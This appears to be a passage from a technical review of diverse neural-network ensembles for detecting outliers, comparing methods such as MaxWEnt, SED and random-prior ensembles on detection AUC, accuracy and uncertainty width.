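One possible reason is that the uncertainty score adds the noise variance that the networks predict for the labels to the variance between their predictions. Suppose an inlier has a predicted noise variance of 9 and a variance between members of 1, for a total of 10. If an outlier has 4 and 3, its total is 7, so it looks more familiar than the inlier even though the variance between members is three times as large. Reporting the two parts separately would show whether this happened.

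MOD, anchored and repulsive ensembles were all within two points of the deep ensemble on average in extrapolation, so rewarding differences between weights, or between predictions on random inputs, did little for detection here. Tuning may partly explain this. De Mathelin and colleagues chose the strength of the diversity reward for MOD, NCL and anchored ensembles by likelihood on inliers, which they say favours too little diversity, but they gave MaxWEnt a fixed, strong setting. A fairer test would also give the other methods the largest diversity reward that keeps inlier accuracy acceptable.

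The test also lacks an obvious control, a simple distance measure. In extrapolation, the distance from the middle of the first principal component separates outliers from inliers by construction, so a one-line formula would detect them almost perfectly. MaxWEnt-SVD resembles a distance measure in the linear case, and the control would show whether it adds anything to computing a distance directly.

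### When better detection comes with better predictions

An ensemble trained to disagree can detect outliers well but classify ordinary inputs very badly. Rubinstein and colleagues score an input by taking the highest probability that any member gives to each class and adding these up over all classes. The total is roughly the number of different answers the members support. With this score, an SED ensemble detected severely corrupted photographs with an AUC of 89.4, compared with 86.1 for the best ordinary ensemble. But the SED ensemble's accuracy on ordinary photographs was 1.0%, because its five members gave five different answers to practically every photograph. This made it unusable as a classifier. The version that best detected unknown classes was still usable, with an accuracy of 82.9%.

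In milder cases, detection improves while accuracy stays about the same. When Rubinstein and colleagues used a smaller frozen network, SED raised the AUC for unknown classes from 80.2 to 81.2 on one collection, but its accuracy on shifted photographs was no better than a deep ensemble's. In 2026, Gillis and colleagues compared a penalty on the members' internal activations with a penalty on similar weights. The activation penalty raised the AUC for detecting photographs of house numbers from 89.2 to 91.2 on one network and from 92.2 to 94.6 on another, but accuracy didn't change. These networks had no class for house numbers, so even a more diverse ensemble could not have classified those photographs correctly.

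MaxWEnt detected outliers better, but its error bars were much wider on ordinary test points. In the extrapolation experiment, their average width was more than 50 with MaxWEnt-SVD, compared with 1 for the deep ensemble. Limiting the size of the random changes to the weights brought the width back to about 1. De Mathelin and colleagues therefore suggest running the network twice, once with the full changes to detect outliers and once with the limited changes to make predictions for inputs that seem familiar. A hospital using this method would still get no better predictions for the patients flagged as outliers.

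A detector can also be too sensitive to be useful. On the traffic images, MaxWEnt-SVD recognised new cameras with an AUC of 96.9, while the deep ensemble scored 52.1. But de Mathelin and colleagues note that a user might expect a vehicle counter to work on a new camera. If the detector flags nearly every image from that camera, the user can't tell which counts are wrong. In their weather test, a warning was clearly needed at 5:30 pm, when raindrops hid many of the vehicles, but the deep ensemble seemed more confident then than before 2:30 pm.

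In practice, disagreement needs to identify the outliers that the ensemble gets wrong, and two ensembles with the same AUC for detecting outliers can differ in how well they do this. Suppose each ensemble misdiagnoses 20 of 100 outlying patients, and the hospital sends the 50 with the highest uncertainty to a doctor. If the first ensemble's uncertainty only reflects how unusual a patient is, and unusualness within this group is unrelated to error, about 10 mistakes remain among the other 50 patients, and accuracy on them is still 80%. If the 50 patients sent to the doctor under the second ensemble include 16 of its 20 mistakes, only four remain among the others, and accuracy on them rises to 92%.

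Diaz-Bone and colleagues measured both properties in September 2026. Their method adds a different fixed random function gᵢ to each member and trains only the other part, fᵢ, so that fᵢ(x) + gᵢ(x) matches the label on the training data. If gᵢ is 2 at a training point, fᵢ learns to subtract 2 there. Far from the training data, there are no labels to train fᵢ to cancel gᵢ, so the random differences remain. In a small regression test, the uncertainty of an ordinary ten-member ensemble collapsed between clusters of training points. Uncertainty also collapsed there when gᵢ was a random ReLU network, because these functions were almost straight lines. When gᵢ was a sum of random cosine waves, uncertainty grew with distance from the data.

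In the simulated cart-and-pole task, a training rule that kept the random functions from contaminating the learned values improved both how well uncertainty separated familiar states from unfamiliar ones and how strongly it correlated with the actual error in the predicted value of a state. The rule also brought the average prediction for the starting state closer to the true value. This gain in accuracy came from removing noise that the random functions had introduced, so it isn't evidence that disagreement makes predictions more accurate.
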